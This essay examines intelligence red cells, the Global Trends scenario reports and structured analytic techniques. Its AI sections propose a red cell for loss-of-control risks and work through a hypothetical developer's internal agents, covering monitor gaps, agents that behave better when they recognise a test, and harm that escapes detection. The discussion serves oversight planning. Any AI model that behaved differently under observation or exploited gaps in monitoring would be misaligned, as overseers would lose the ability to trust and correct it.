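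On October 7, 2023, Hamas broke through the Gaza border and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli news organisations later reported that the head of the unit had disputed the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred, in writing and more than once, in the weeks before the attack. The reports suggest that the unit did its job but failed to persuade his superiors. Without the full texts, it is hard to say how good the warnings were, since predicting another round of rockets is very different from predicting an invasion.

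Sincere dissent from within the regular chain of analysis also failed. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year before. In July 2023, an analyst in the signals intelligence service warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed her scenario as imaginary. She had evidence and believed her own warning, the two things critics usually say devil's advocates lack.

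### Novelists at Homeland Security

By the time the 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security's Analytic Red Cell was already inviting outsiders, including the thriller writer Brad Meltzer, to think up terrorist plots. Richard Clarke had learned about aircraft as weapons from a novelist. Novelists are practised at working out a plot in detail, and they have no stake in defending an agency's assumptions.

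They are also practised at making unlikely events seem convincing, which is a drawback in an adviser on risk. In September 2004 the programme produced a paper on how terrorists might exploit a hurricane, which would require two rare events at once. A year later Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, and terrorists played no part in the disaster. There seems to be no published evaluation of whether the sessions changed anyone's defences.

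### Whether assigned dissent changes minds

Colby's managers suspected that playing a part makes dissent artificial, and psychologists have tested that idea. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which one member argued the same view as an assigned devil's advocate. The role-play took three forms, which differed in what the others knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led to more and better ideas than any of the three. In a related study, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could even lead people to think of more arguments for the position they already held.

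Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran a similar test in 2002 with 201 employees and managers, in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option before they met, while in others one member favoured a different one. Half the groups also used a devil's advocacy procedure. The researchers recorded whether the groups asked for information that supported or contradicted their preferred choice. Real disagreement did more than the procedure to stop groups from seeking mainly supporting information.

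Assigned dissent can still help. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues had groups of business students analyse a company's strategy. Groups that used devil's advocacy made better recommendations than those that sought consensus, though they liked working together less. Role-play may therefore be better than no dissent but still a poor substitute for real disagreement. All these groups worked briefly on a set problem, and the experimenters judged their ideas, searches or recommendations. None of the experiments tested whether a group foresaw a real surprise.

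The Red Cell falls between Nemeth's two conditions. Its members have orders to disagree, but because they choose their own topics, they can write about things that really worry them. If the experimental results apply to the Red Cell, this freedom may matter more than its official permission to disagree.

### How such units fail

The label can turn a sincere dissenter into a role-player. George Ball, a senior State Department official, genuinely opposed escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, who worked in the Johnson administration, wrote in 1968 that colleagues encouraged Ball to become the in-house devil's advocate. He stated his objections at each meeting, they felt they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued. Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly suggested to Zenko that a unit called a red team marginalises itself because everyone can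 dismiss its members as gadflies. Zenko replied that Tenet had picked the name "Red Cell" because it sounded alluring and conspiratorial, but conceded that readers do get used to a unit that always thinks differently.

A red team can be right and still be ignored. In February 2003 a British red team on Iraq warned that al Qaeda initially shared the coalition's goal of removing Saddam, and that afterwards American and British troops would be "a rich target". It added that al Qaeda might kill civilians to discredit the occupiers. All of this happened, and the official British inquiry later found the planning for the aftermath wholly inadequate. Before September 11, the FAA's red team repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The agency did little with the results, according to Zenko, although they demonstrated actual weaknesses and required far less imagination than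 a Red Cell memorandum.

For this reason Zenko lists the boss's support first among his best practices. Without it, a red team gets no money or access, and nobody acts on its findings. That support can also be lost. The Pentagon used red teams in its major strategy reviews of 2006 and 2010, but Inside Defense's *DOD Begins QDR Without Red Team, Increasing Attention On NDP* (2013) reported that it began the next one without any. Depending on the boss's support also gives a red team a reason to avoid challenging the boss's favourite beliefs.

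Mirror-imaging is harder to fix through staffing, because a contrarian from the same background may share the assumptions that matter. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early Red Cell was "way too masculine and way too white" and therefore likely to miss how the developing world saw things. Even a faithful impersonation of an adversary may not be much use. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had people who played the Islamic State, but Zenko said that commanders did not find this very practical.

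Some practitioners now prefer to spread the habit of challenge through the whole organisation. The *Red Teaming Handbook* from the British defence ministry's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, describes techniques that people can apply to their own problems without forming a special team. An article in War on the Rocks recommends training all planners to test assumptions, and using forecasts to trigger a review of those assumptions. Colby's managers had said much the same in 1974. But this habit is the first thing busy analysts drop, whereas a separate unit at least protects some people's time for it. The CIA's inspector general found that one group in the Counterterrorist Center had produced only one piece of alternative analysis before September 11, and its analysts recalled that they "did not have the luxury".

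The hunt for Bin Ladin is a more encouraging example. In 2011, when CIA analysts believed they had found him in a compound in Pakistan, officials had a separate team review the evidence. According to later accounts, the most sceptical reviewer put the chance that he was there at about 40%, while the CIA's lead analyst put it at about 95%. President Obama treated the odds as roughly even and ordered the raid. The reviewers had a specific claim to assess, put numbers on their doubts and reported to someone who was about to decide. These conditions rarely hold for a paper on a threat that nobody has seen yet.

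### A red cell for AI

The Red Cell could write from Bin Ladin's point of view because he was a person with aims, a history and a need for recruits. An AI system could do great harm with no such person behind it, if its developers trained it towards a measure that only partly matched what they wanted, or if many systems interacted in a way that no one designed. If a system did pursue something like a goal of its own, a red cell member who asked "what would I do in its place?" would probably give it human motives such as ambition or resentment. This kind of mirror-imaging misled analysts even when their subjects were human, as with Soviet generals.

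Members would therefore have to start from how the systems behave. They would need access to the models, test results and records of odd incidents, along with people who can interpret them. Tenet could leave out the terrorism specialists because an intelligent outsider can follow a report about terrorists, but an AI red cell without anyone who had trained a large model would be likely to invent impossible failures and overlook possible ones. An AI red cell would have one great advantage over Tenet's, because a developer can come close to rerunning a model's decisions under different conditions, which nobody could do with Bin Ladin's. AI red-teaming, which probes a particular model for harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, already uses this. A red cell would ask which possibilities nobody is testing for, and what result would make its own members drop a scenario.

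It would also have to study the developer. Zenko says it is harder to red-team yourself than an enemy, and cites General Motors, which for years failed to fix a faulty ignition switch that killed people. In his account, the lawyers who investigated in 2014 found the causes inside the company, where the board stressed quarterly profits, engineers were told to describe defects in mild language, and committees studied problems endlessly. He thinks a red team might have caught the problem, but also might not have.

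An AI company's red cell would write for the people who profit from the product. Tenet risked little when he asked for papers that annoyed his analysts, but a chief executive who acts on a paper about loss of control may have to delay a valuable model. That is a reason to send the papers to somebody outside the company as well. Nemeth's results are a reason to recruit people who already disagree, including some who expect a loss of control and some who think it far-fetched, instead of asking employees who all hold one view to argue the other.

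## How the Global Trends scenarios fared against later events

The Red Cell wrote short, mostly secret papers for a few senior officials, and outsiders can check only the handful that have become public. By contrast, the National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts draft the American intelligence agencies' joint estimates, published seven long reports in its *Global Trends* series between 1997 and 2021. Each described how the world might look some fifteen or twenty years later. The target years of the first four (2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025) have passed, so anyone can compare what the council imagined with what happened.

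Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council when it wrote the 2017 edition, wanted the reports unclassified for a practical reason. He wrote that if he had given policy officials a long secret document about the distant future, they would have thanked him and never opened it. He also thought secret information was little help in looking more than a year or so ahead. His staff instead consulted more than two thousand people in over thirty countries, including students in Mexico City and entrepreneurs in Bangalore.

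### From drivers to scenarios

Analysts start with drivers, the forces they expect to shape many other things. For the edition of December 2000, the council and its outside experts chose seven: population, natural resources and the environment, science and technology, the world economy, governance, future conflict, and the role of the United States. Analysts then ask how predictable each one is. Population is fairly predictable, since everyone who will be 20 or older in 2040 was alive in 2020. Cooperation between governments is much harder to predict. The 2008 edition has a table with "relative certainties" on one side and "key uncertainties" on the other.

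Textbooks recommend building scenarios by choosing two important uncertainties that do not depend much on each other and crossing them. For example, analysts might ask whether world trade will keep opening up and whether most governments will work well. Two answers to each question make four combinations, and the analysts write a story for each. Open trade with capable governments looks much like "Inclusive Globalization", one of the four futures in the 2000 edition, and open trade with bad government looks like "Pernicious Globalization", in which elites thrive and most people gain little. The other two, about rival regions and an inward-looking America, do not fit the grid, because the council used its drivers more loosely than the textbooks recommend. For the 2021 edition, it instead asked three questions (how severe global problems become, how states and other groups deal with each other,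 and what governments put first) and wrote five scenarios from the answers.

The council also tried to make the scenarios readable. In 2004 it wrote them as a letter from the head of the World Economic Forum, a diary entry by the UN secretary-general, a letter from an invented grandson of Bin Ladin, and text messages between arms dealers.

None of the four scenarios had a probability attached, which was normal for the series. Those in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008) were meant to "illustrate some of the many ways" in which the drivers might interact. One good reason to leave probabilities out is that a detailed story is unlikely to come true in full. If it needs ten independent events that each have an 80% chance, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Four or five stories also do not cover every possible future, so their probabilities would not add up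 to 100%. A busy reader who saw "3%" at the top of a scenario might also skip it, although it was written to make people think about something they would otherwise ignore. By 2017 the council had even dropped the year from the report's title because, as Treverton wrote in the foreword to the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, it suggested "a false precision".

### What could count as a hit

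Each report mixes dated claims, statements about trends, and scenarios. Scoring means something different for each.

Claims with dates are the easiest to score. In 2004 the council wrote that China's output would exceed that of every Western economy except the United States by 2020, and in 2020 anyone could check the claim. If a claim also has a probability, a scorer can measure how good the forecast was, not just whether the event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the average over many forecasts shows whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

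Trend statements are harder to judge. The Washington Times (2017) quoted the council's prediction that over the next five years "global growth will slow", which specifies neither an amount nor a baseline. Growth picked up in 2017. The average for 2017 to 2021 was lower than for the previous five years, but mostly because of the pandemic. Whether the council was right therefore depends on which years one counts and whether one gives it credit for a pandemic slowdown.

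A scenario without a probability cannot be wrong. The letter from Bin Ladin's grandson, for example, describes a new caliph, a religious leader who claims authority over all Muslims. In 2004, one reader might have given this a 1% chance of happening by 2020, another 10% and a third 50%, and all three could have agreed with every word of the scenario. If they had written down their numbers and agreed on what would count as a caliphate, their Brier scores after the Islamic State proclaimed one in 2014 would have been 0.98, 0.81 and 0.25. The council would have no score whether or not anyone had proclaimed a caliphate, because it didn't say how likely that was.

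Judging the scenarios instead by whether the real future fell within their range would tell us little, because four loosely written futures cover a lot of ground, and a careful reader can usually find a piece of the present in each. The 2008 edition includes a future president's diary about a flood that devastates Manhattan in October 2020. Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan in October 2012. The resemblance is striking, but it does not show whether the council understood flood risk better than anyone else.

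Even a clearly correct forecast should be compared with what a simpler method would have predicted. By 2004 China's economy had been growing fast for a quarter of a century, and anyone extending that trend could have predicted that it would overtake Germany's.

### A sample of the record

The statements below are useful as illustrations, but they can't be used to calculate a hit rate because they deal with subjects that turned out to matter. To calculate one, somebody would have to list every testable claim in the reports before looking up any outcomes.

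| Edition | What the council wrote | Kind of statement | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Military tension on the Korean peninsula will end within about fifteen years | Dated claim | North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the standoff continues | Miss |
| 1997 | Saddam Hussein will no longer rule Iraq by 2010 | Dated claim | An American-led invasion removed him in 2003 | Hit |
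| 2000 | Terrorists will increasingly aim for mass casualties | Trend | Al Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people nine months later | Hit, though very general |
| 2004 | A new caliph wins followers in many countries but does not control a territory | Scenario | The Islamic State proclaimed a caliphate in 2014 and held much of Iraq and Syria | No score possible |
| 2004 | The world economy will be about 80% larger in 2020 than in 2000, despite periodic financial crises | Dated claim | It was about 70% larger at market exchange rates and nearly twice as large after adjusting for prices; it shrank in 2009 | Roughly right on growth, no specific warning of the 2008 crisis |
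| 2004 | China's output will exceed that of every Western economy except the United States by 2020 | Dated claim | China passed Germany in 2007 | Hit |
| 2004 | Oil will supply a larger share of the world's energy by 2020 | Dated claim | Its share fell from about 39% to 31% | Miss |
| 2008 | Fewer countries will be able to expand oil and gas production much, and unstable areas will dominate it | Trend | American crude production more than doubled within ten years | Miss |
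| 2008 | A new respiratory disease could cause a pandemic by 2025 | Possibility | Covid-19 spread worldwide in 2020 | No score possible |
| 2012 | China's economy will probably pass America's a few years before 2030 | Dated claim | In 2026 it is ahead after adjusting for prices but well behind at market exchange rates | Open |
| 2017 | A pandemic in 2023 sharply reduces travel and trade | Scenario | Covid-19 did so three years earlier | No score possible |

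The caliphate scenario has made the 2004 edition famous, and Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) called that edition eerily prescient in some ways and "totally off in others". Both descriptions fit the scenario. The council imagined a caliph with a spiritual following across the world but no state, whereas the Islamic State seized territory first and then claimed such a following. It had lost the last of that territory by March 2019. The lesson the council drew from its story has held up very well. It said that a caliphate could be dangerous without succeeding completely, and that proclaiming one could produce a new generation of terrorists. The council also expected similar but more scattered groups to supersede al Qaeda by 2020, which was about half right, because the Islamic State overshadowed al Qaeda but did not replace it.

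The 2000 edition is more relevant to whether anyone can make imagination routine, because the council published it only nine months before September 11. It warned that terrorists might try to use chemical or biological weapons against the United States itself, so The Washington Times (2012) was a little unfair to say that it mentioned neither al Qaeda nor the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. But the report listed this among many other dangers. A correct statement about a trend can be too general for officials to act on, and nothing in the report would have led them to think about airliners. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that people inside and outside the agencies had noticed the growing threat from non-state groups, but "there wasn't enough imagination" to see where it could lead.

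The council missed the financial crisis in a similar way. In 2000 it listed a long American downturn among the risks to the world economy, but it expected the cause to be the trade deficit and a loss of foreign confidence, not mortgages and banks. In 2004 it thought the world economy had enough momentum to get through occasional crises. The next edition appeared in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when the crisis was already under way.

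The council usually predicted the direction of China's development correctly but misjudged its speed. As late as 2008, it expected China to have the world's second-largest economy by 2025, but China reached that rank in 2010. In the 2012 edition, the council said a review of its earlier reports had found that they tended to underestimate how fast things change. It then predicted that China's economy would soon overtake that of the United States, which may have been an overcorrection.

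The council's record on energy was worse. In 2008 it expected energy to become scarce, although the techniques that would release enormous amounts of oil and gas from American shale were already in use. In 2012, with the boom under way, it wrote that the United States might become energy independent within ten to twenty years. The country became a net energy exporter in 2019. Like most forecasters, the council was much better at predicting where a change would lead once the change had started.

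The pandemic passages are probably the best part of the series. In 2004 the council wrote that some experts thought a new pandemic was only a matter of time, and that one could halt travel and trade for a long time. In 2008 it described a new, easily transmitted respiratory disease that might emerge where people live close to animals, perhaps in China. It thought a flu virus was the most likely cause but also named the coronavirus that causes SARS. Its worst case was far deadlier than Covid-19, with tens of millions of American deaths. In 2012 it listed a severe pandemic among possible shocks, and in 2017 it included one, with a date, in a scenario. The 2021 edition described Covid-19 as the worst global disruption since the Second World War, according to World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community Looks Ahead With Anxiety*.

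### Artificial intelligence in the reports

AI became a major subject of the series only in 2017. In the early editions the council wrote about information technology in general, and in 2008 about service robots that might look after the elderly. The 2012 edition has more on robotics, self-driving vehicles and the analysis of very large data sets. In 2017 the council treated AI mostly as a threat to jobs, warning that automation and AI might change industries faster than economies could adjust.

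In 2021 the council went further and named "runaway AI" as a risk to human existence, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It called such events improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and recommended developing resilience strategies in advance. This is more than one might expect from a government report published twenty months before ChatGPT. But the council did not explain how an AI system might escape control, what the first signs would be or how improbable it was, and none of the five scenarios centered on people losing control of AI. The 2000 edition had mentioned terrorists with biological weapons in much the same way. By contrast, AI 2027, a scenario published by a group of independent forecasters in 2025, describes such a loss of control almost month by month, which makes its errors far easier to identify.

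### Prediction or preparation

Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' forecasts, reviewed the series in *Trending Upward*, a 2012 article in Foreign Policy. They were sympathetic, but not optimistic about the task. They wrote that most experts who try to predict events five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps" (quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, 2012), and the council was looking three or four times as far ahead. They wanted the council to give possible futures "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities" (quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…*, 2012), and argued that even a small gain in accuracy could matter a lot to national security. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument for numerical forecasts that analysts keep updating,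 and added that officials would have to learn to think in probabilities too.

In its defence, the National Intelligence Council wrote in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* that its goal was "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040" but to help officials and citizens prepare for a range of futures. This is a fair defence of the scenarios, but a much weaker defence of the many sentences in which the council wrote that something "will" happen. Horowitz and Tetlock themselves accepted part of it. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *analyzing the future* (2012), they said that the exercise has value even if it hardly improves our knowledge of the future, because of what happens while people are producing it.

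If the aim is preparation, though, the council should be judged on whether anybody prepared, and by that test its pandemic passages look less impressive. The United States had sixteen years of such warnings and was still badly short of masks and tests in the spring of 2020. The government had made one large effort, in November 2005, when President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu. The council had published its own warning only months before, which may have helped, but nobody seems to have said so. Bush's homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, later recalled that he had been alarmed by a book he read that summer, John Barry's history of the 1918 influenza. As in the awkward story of Richard Clarke and the Tom Clancy novels, a popular book got the credit rather than an intelligence warning.

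Part of the difficulty is that intelligence agencies are not allowed to tell policymakers what to do. Diplomatic Courier pointed out that the council therefore could not offer recommendations or solutions, so somebody else had to turn each scenario into a decision. Policymakers could also reject what they read. From 2004 onwards the council described a world in which the United States was losing some of its relative power, but according to EUISS (2021), the European Union's security think tank, the American foreign-policy elite refused to accept this. The Japan Times (2021) concluded from the series that insight is wasted when policymakers ignore it.

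The council may not have had to choose between stories and numbers. It could have kept the letter from Bin Ladin's grandson and added a few questions with probabilities, such as whether any group would proclaim a caliphate by 2015 and hold a large city for a year. The letter would have made people take the idea seriously, and the answers would gradually have shown which scenario the world was moving towards. With a fifteen-year horizon, most analysts would have left the job long before they learned how they had done. Questions about the next two or three years would have given them earlier feedback. They would also have usefully shown how little anyone knew about the far end of the period.

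Little research has examined why the reports went wrong. James Wirtz, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Roger George, a former CIA analyst, reexamined the 2008 edition and found several analytical biases. In the summary accompanying *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 2022), they complained that scholars and practitioners had spent relatively little time on what makes such forecasts accurate, or on why some important developments "escape notice altogether".

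### How the series ended

The eighth edition was due in 2025. On August 20 of that year, Tulsi Gabbard announced that she was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that produced the reports, and the draft went no further. Gabbard was the director of national intelligence, an office created as a result of the 9/11 Commission's proposals.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gave two reasons in its *Fact Sheet* on the cuts. It accused the group of neglecting its original purpose. It also said that Gabbard's team had carefully reviewed the draft and found that it violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards" (the rules for analysts on sources, argument and uncertainty) to promote a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. The decision was part of a much larger reduction in staff. The office had nearly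 2,000 employees when Gabbard took over in February and would end up with about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on the staff's professionalism "offensive and wrong", according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Others suggested that the real objection was to the draft's treatment of climate change, which conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels. Paul Pillar, the former CIA officer who had also criticised the 9/11 Commission, argued in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that earlier editions had been prescient about pandemics and migration.

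The draft may have been bad. Analysts sometimes let their politics into their work, and a report on the next twenty years has fewer hard facts to constrain them than most reports do. But Gabbard's office quoted no passage from the draft and named no standard that it broke, so an outsider cannot check the charge. The office also accused the draft of both breaching tradecraft and running counter to the president's priorities, which are very different charges. A breach of tradecraft is a fault in the reasoning, while a forecast that runs counter to a president's priorities may be a bad forecast or the one the president most needs to read. The agencies' own standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations.

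Gabbard's other actions do not help her case. In the spring she had fired the council's acting heads after they approved an assessment on Venezuela that contradicted the administration, and she then quietly added a new layer of approval for the council's reports, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The day before she closed the group, she revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials, many with ties to Democratic administrations (NOTUS, *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff*). Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argued that such measures teach analysts to keep quiet if they want to keep their jobs. That would harm any analysis, especially the kind meant to raise unwelcome possibilities.

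Gabbard herself left in 2026, and in July the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as her successor by 51 votes to 47 (ABC News, *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, 2026). The series has not returned so far. In October, Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) described a further reorganisation of analysis in a weakened office, under an official named Trent Maul, but by early December there was no public sign of a new futures group. Reviving the series would take time, because each edition needed months of work by people who knew how to do it.

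The same office still publishes a different public report, an annual assessment of threats, which the law requires. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) appeared in March and includes a section on AI, though it looks mainly at the coming year. *Global Trends* seems to have rested on custom, which lasted 28 years under presidents of both parties and then ended abruptly. A legal duty to publish would have made the series harder to end, but it would not have determined its contents. The Center for Climate & Security (2026) regarded the 2026 threat assessment as further evidence that the administration was politicising climate analysis, and repeated a warning that destroying the government's capacity to analyse future trends, including AI, puts national security at risk.

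The British defence ministry still runs a similar series, now looking out to 2055, and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Global Foresight 2036* (2026). Some of the American group's former staff have also continued this work outside government. If Treverton is right that secrets hardly help with the distant future, outsiders lose little by working without them on migration or the rise of China. They lose more on AI, because much of the best evidence is inside private companies.

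## Structured analytic techniques and the evidence for them

Red cells and scenario writing require unusual people and a lot of time, but most analysts work to a deadline on a subject they already know well. American intelligence agencies teach these analysts structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures that make their reasoning visible and open to challenge. In principle, anyone can follow one of these procedures on any subject, so they are probably the closest thing the agencies have to a routine for imagination.

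### From a law to a handbook

The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the new director of national intelligence 180 days to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their own conclusions, "as appropriate". The relevant section leaves the choice of method to the agencies. It does not mention structured techniques, although several scholars have written that the act requires analysts to use them.

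The agencies chose techniques partly because of Iraq, where analysts had built a confident judgement on unexamined assumptions. Managers can also teach a written procedure in a short course and point to the training when overseers ask what has changed. The CIA's school for analysts issued *A Tradecraft Primer* in 2005, and a 2009 edition for the whole government is public. The primer opens with the "mind-set" challenge, the difficulty of judging foreign actors with incomplete information and a limited human mind. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which based its introductory courses on such techniques, issued a companion volume, also called *A Tradecraft Primer*, in 2008.

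ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced a 2007 version, set rules for all the intelligence agencies. Analysts must state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should assess plausible alternatives, particularly when an unlikely event could have a large impact. When they express a likelihood, they must use terms from a fixed scale, on which "unlikely" means 20–45% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. These rules cover much of what the Commission's four steps left out. A 2022 provision in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, due to expire in December 2027, requires every agency to train its analysts in the standards each year.

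### Five techniques

In a key assumptions check, analysts write down the current judgement for everyone to see, then list every premise it requires, including unstated ones. They ask why each premise must be true and when it might fail, and keep those the judgement depends on. The 2009 primer gives the example of the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. Many people assumed that the killer was a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were two Black men in a blue Chevrolet. The FAA's analysts could have used this procedure in 1999 to list their premise that hijackers would want to negotiate, but listing it would have helped only if someone had then doubted it.

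High-impact/low-probability analysis is for events that everyone agrees are unlikely. Analysts define the outcome precisely and devise one or more plausible pathways to it, including triggers such as a leader's sudden illness. For each pathway, they list signs that it has begun and factors that could divert it. They do not have to argue that the event will happen, so the exercise is easier to propose in an office where most people think it won't.

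In what-if analysis, analysts suppose that the event has already happened and work backwards, specifying what must have occurred at each stage. They then consider the consequences and list signs to monitor. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, describe a National Intelligence Council example in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. Several agencies assumed a damaging event and examined its possible catalysts, timing, actors, targets and methods. In line with the technique, the analysts did not estimate the event's likelihood, so a reader would have learned a lot about how it might come about but not how much to worry about it.

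The premortem applies a similar idea to a group's own plan or assessment. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, devised it for project teams, and intelligence trainers adapted it. The leader asks the group to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until every reason has been read, and the group revises the plan. Because the exercise assumes failure, an employee can point out problems without seeming disloyal, and can look clever for doing so.

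Analysis of competing hypotheses is the best known of the five. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that seems good enough. Analysts list all the reasonable hypotheses and the important evidence in a matrix, with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Taking one item at a time, they mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, and discard it if it fits them all equally well. They then rank the hypotheses by how little evidence counts against them, because a false explanation can have plenty of evidence in its favour. Finally, they check how far the ranking depends on a few items and name future events that would change it.

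### An AI question worked through two of them

Suppose that an imaginary AI developer's safety staff have written, "Our internal agents will cause no serious outside harm in 2027." Internal agents are those a company uses for its own programming and research. To make the claim testable, the staff define serious harm as a death, or at least $100 million in damage, outside the company. A key assumptions check might produce this list:

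| Assumption | Reason to believe it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach important outside systems | They work in closed environments with few passwords | An audit finds working passwords for customers' systems |
| Monitors would catch a harmful action in time | They caught most of the misbehaviour that testers planted | Staff review many actions hours after the agents take them |
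| The agents behave at work as they do in tests | Test results and daily logs look alike | The agents behave better when they can tell it is a test |
| Somebody will stop them if something looks wrong | A named manager has the authority | The manager ignored earlier alarms to meet a deadline |
| A harmless 2026 is a good guide to 2027 | The work is much the same | The company introduces a stronger model or runs ten times as many agents |

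The last assumption is easy to overlook because a good record feels like evidence rather than an assumption. How strong that evidence is depends on why the record is good. The staff can examine this by comparing four competing hypotheses for a year without known serious harm: the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous, they attempt it often but safeguards stop them, they lack the access to do serious damage, or they have done serious damage that nobody has traced to them.

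| Evidence | Rarely attempt it | Safeguards stop them | Lack access | Untraced harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reported serious harm | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Monitors blocked several attempts to use forbidden passwords | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| With safeguards off in a test, agents seldom broke rules | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Agents hold working passwords for customers' systems | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
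| Monitors review only half of the agents' actions | Fits | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |

The staff should discard the top row, even though that fact is probably what made them confident. This is a real success for the technique. But in the remaining rows, untraced harm ranks first because nothing conflicts with it, which is odd because deaths and $100 million losses are hard to miss.

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) identified the cause of this problem, which is that Heuer's method ignores how plausible each hypothesis was before anyone looked at the evidence. Suppose the staff had thought there was a 2% chance of untraced harm, and that the evidence is four times as likely if it occurred as if it did not. The prior odds are 2 to 98, the new odds are 8 to 98, and the probability rises to about 8%. That is high enough to justify searching the logs,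 but untraced harm is still far from the leading explanation. The council also objected that analysts may misread what an item shows if they don't estimate how likely it would be under each hypothesis. A rating of "fits" covers both an item that a hypothesis strongly predicts and one that it barely allows.

### How often analysts use the techniques

In their pilot study, Artner and colleagues read 63 documents from 2013 and 2014, including 29 CIA assessments and 14 National Intelligence Council products. They found explicit use of a structured technique in 18 of them: 6 CIA assessments, 4 council products and 8 of the other 20 documents. Alternative scenarios were the most common technique. The real number may be a little higher, since analysts do not always mention an assumptions check or a brainstorming session in the final text.

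The documents that didn't use structured techniques showed deep expertise, but they typically gave a single outcome and assumed that current trends would continue. Those that used the techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. One CIA assessment examined the four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, including whether any was no longer true. In a paper from the council, the reviewers found a crucial but questionable assumption that nobody had checked.

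This evidence is encouraging but rather weak. The reviewers could see which documents used a technique, judged quality themselves, and did not measure accuracy. A paper built on alternative scenarios will also contain alternatives almost by definition. The analysts had chosen when to use the techniques, and may have picked subjects that suited them. The reviewers also found that most papers with scenarios did not explain where the scenarios came from, and that some indicators were too general to detect. They doubted that senior officials would follow the logic of several opposing outcomes without a clear conclusion. RAND proposed a larger study, but the agencies did not fund one.

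For his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency and interviewed 15 of them. One in three said they never used structured analytic techniques. Analysts with training were more likely to use them, with an association of 0.41 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Belief in the techniques' value was more weakly associated with use, at 0.23, and barely passed the usual threshold of statistical significance.

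Time pressure made no detectable difference, which is surprising because almost all of RAND's interviewees said that many analysts find the techniques too slow. A survey of 80 people could miss a modest effect. Analysts may also find it easier to say they are too busy to use the techniques than to say they doubt their value.

### What the experiments found

The early experiments gave mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy on one problem but had little effect on another. In 2004, the Mitre Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

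Coulthart then reviewed research on twelve techniques, drawing a random sample from more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and analysis of competing hypotheses. He also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. This is a problem for Heuer's method, whose main instruction is to look for such evidence. A small experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same.

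Later tests have given the method less support. In an experiment published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use analysis of competing hypotheses or to work as they liked on a task with a calculable right answer. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

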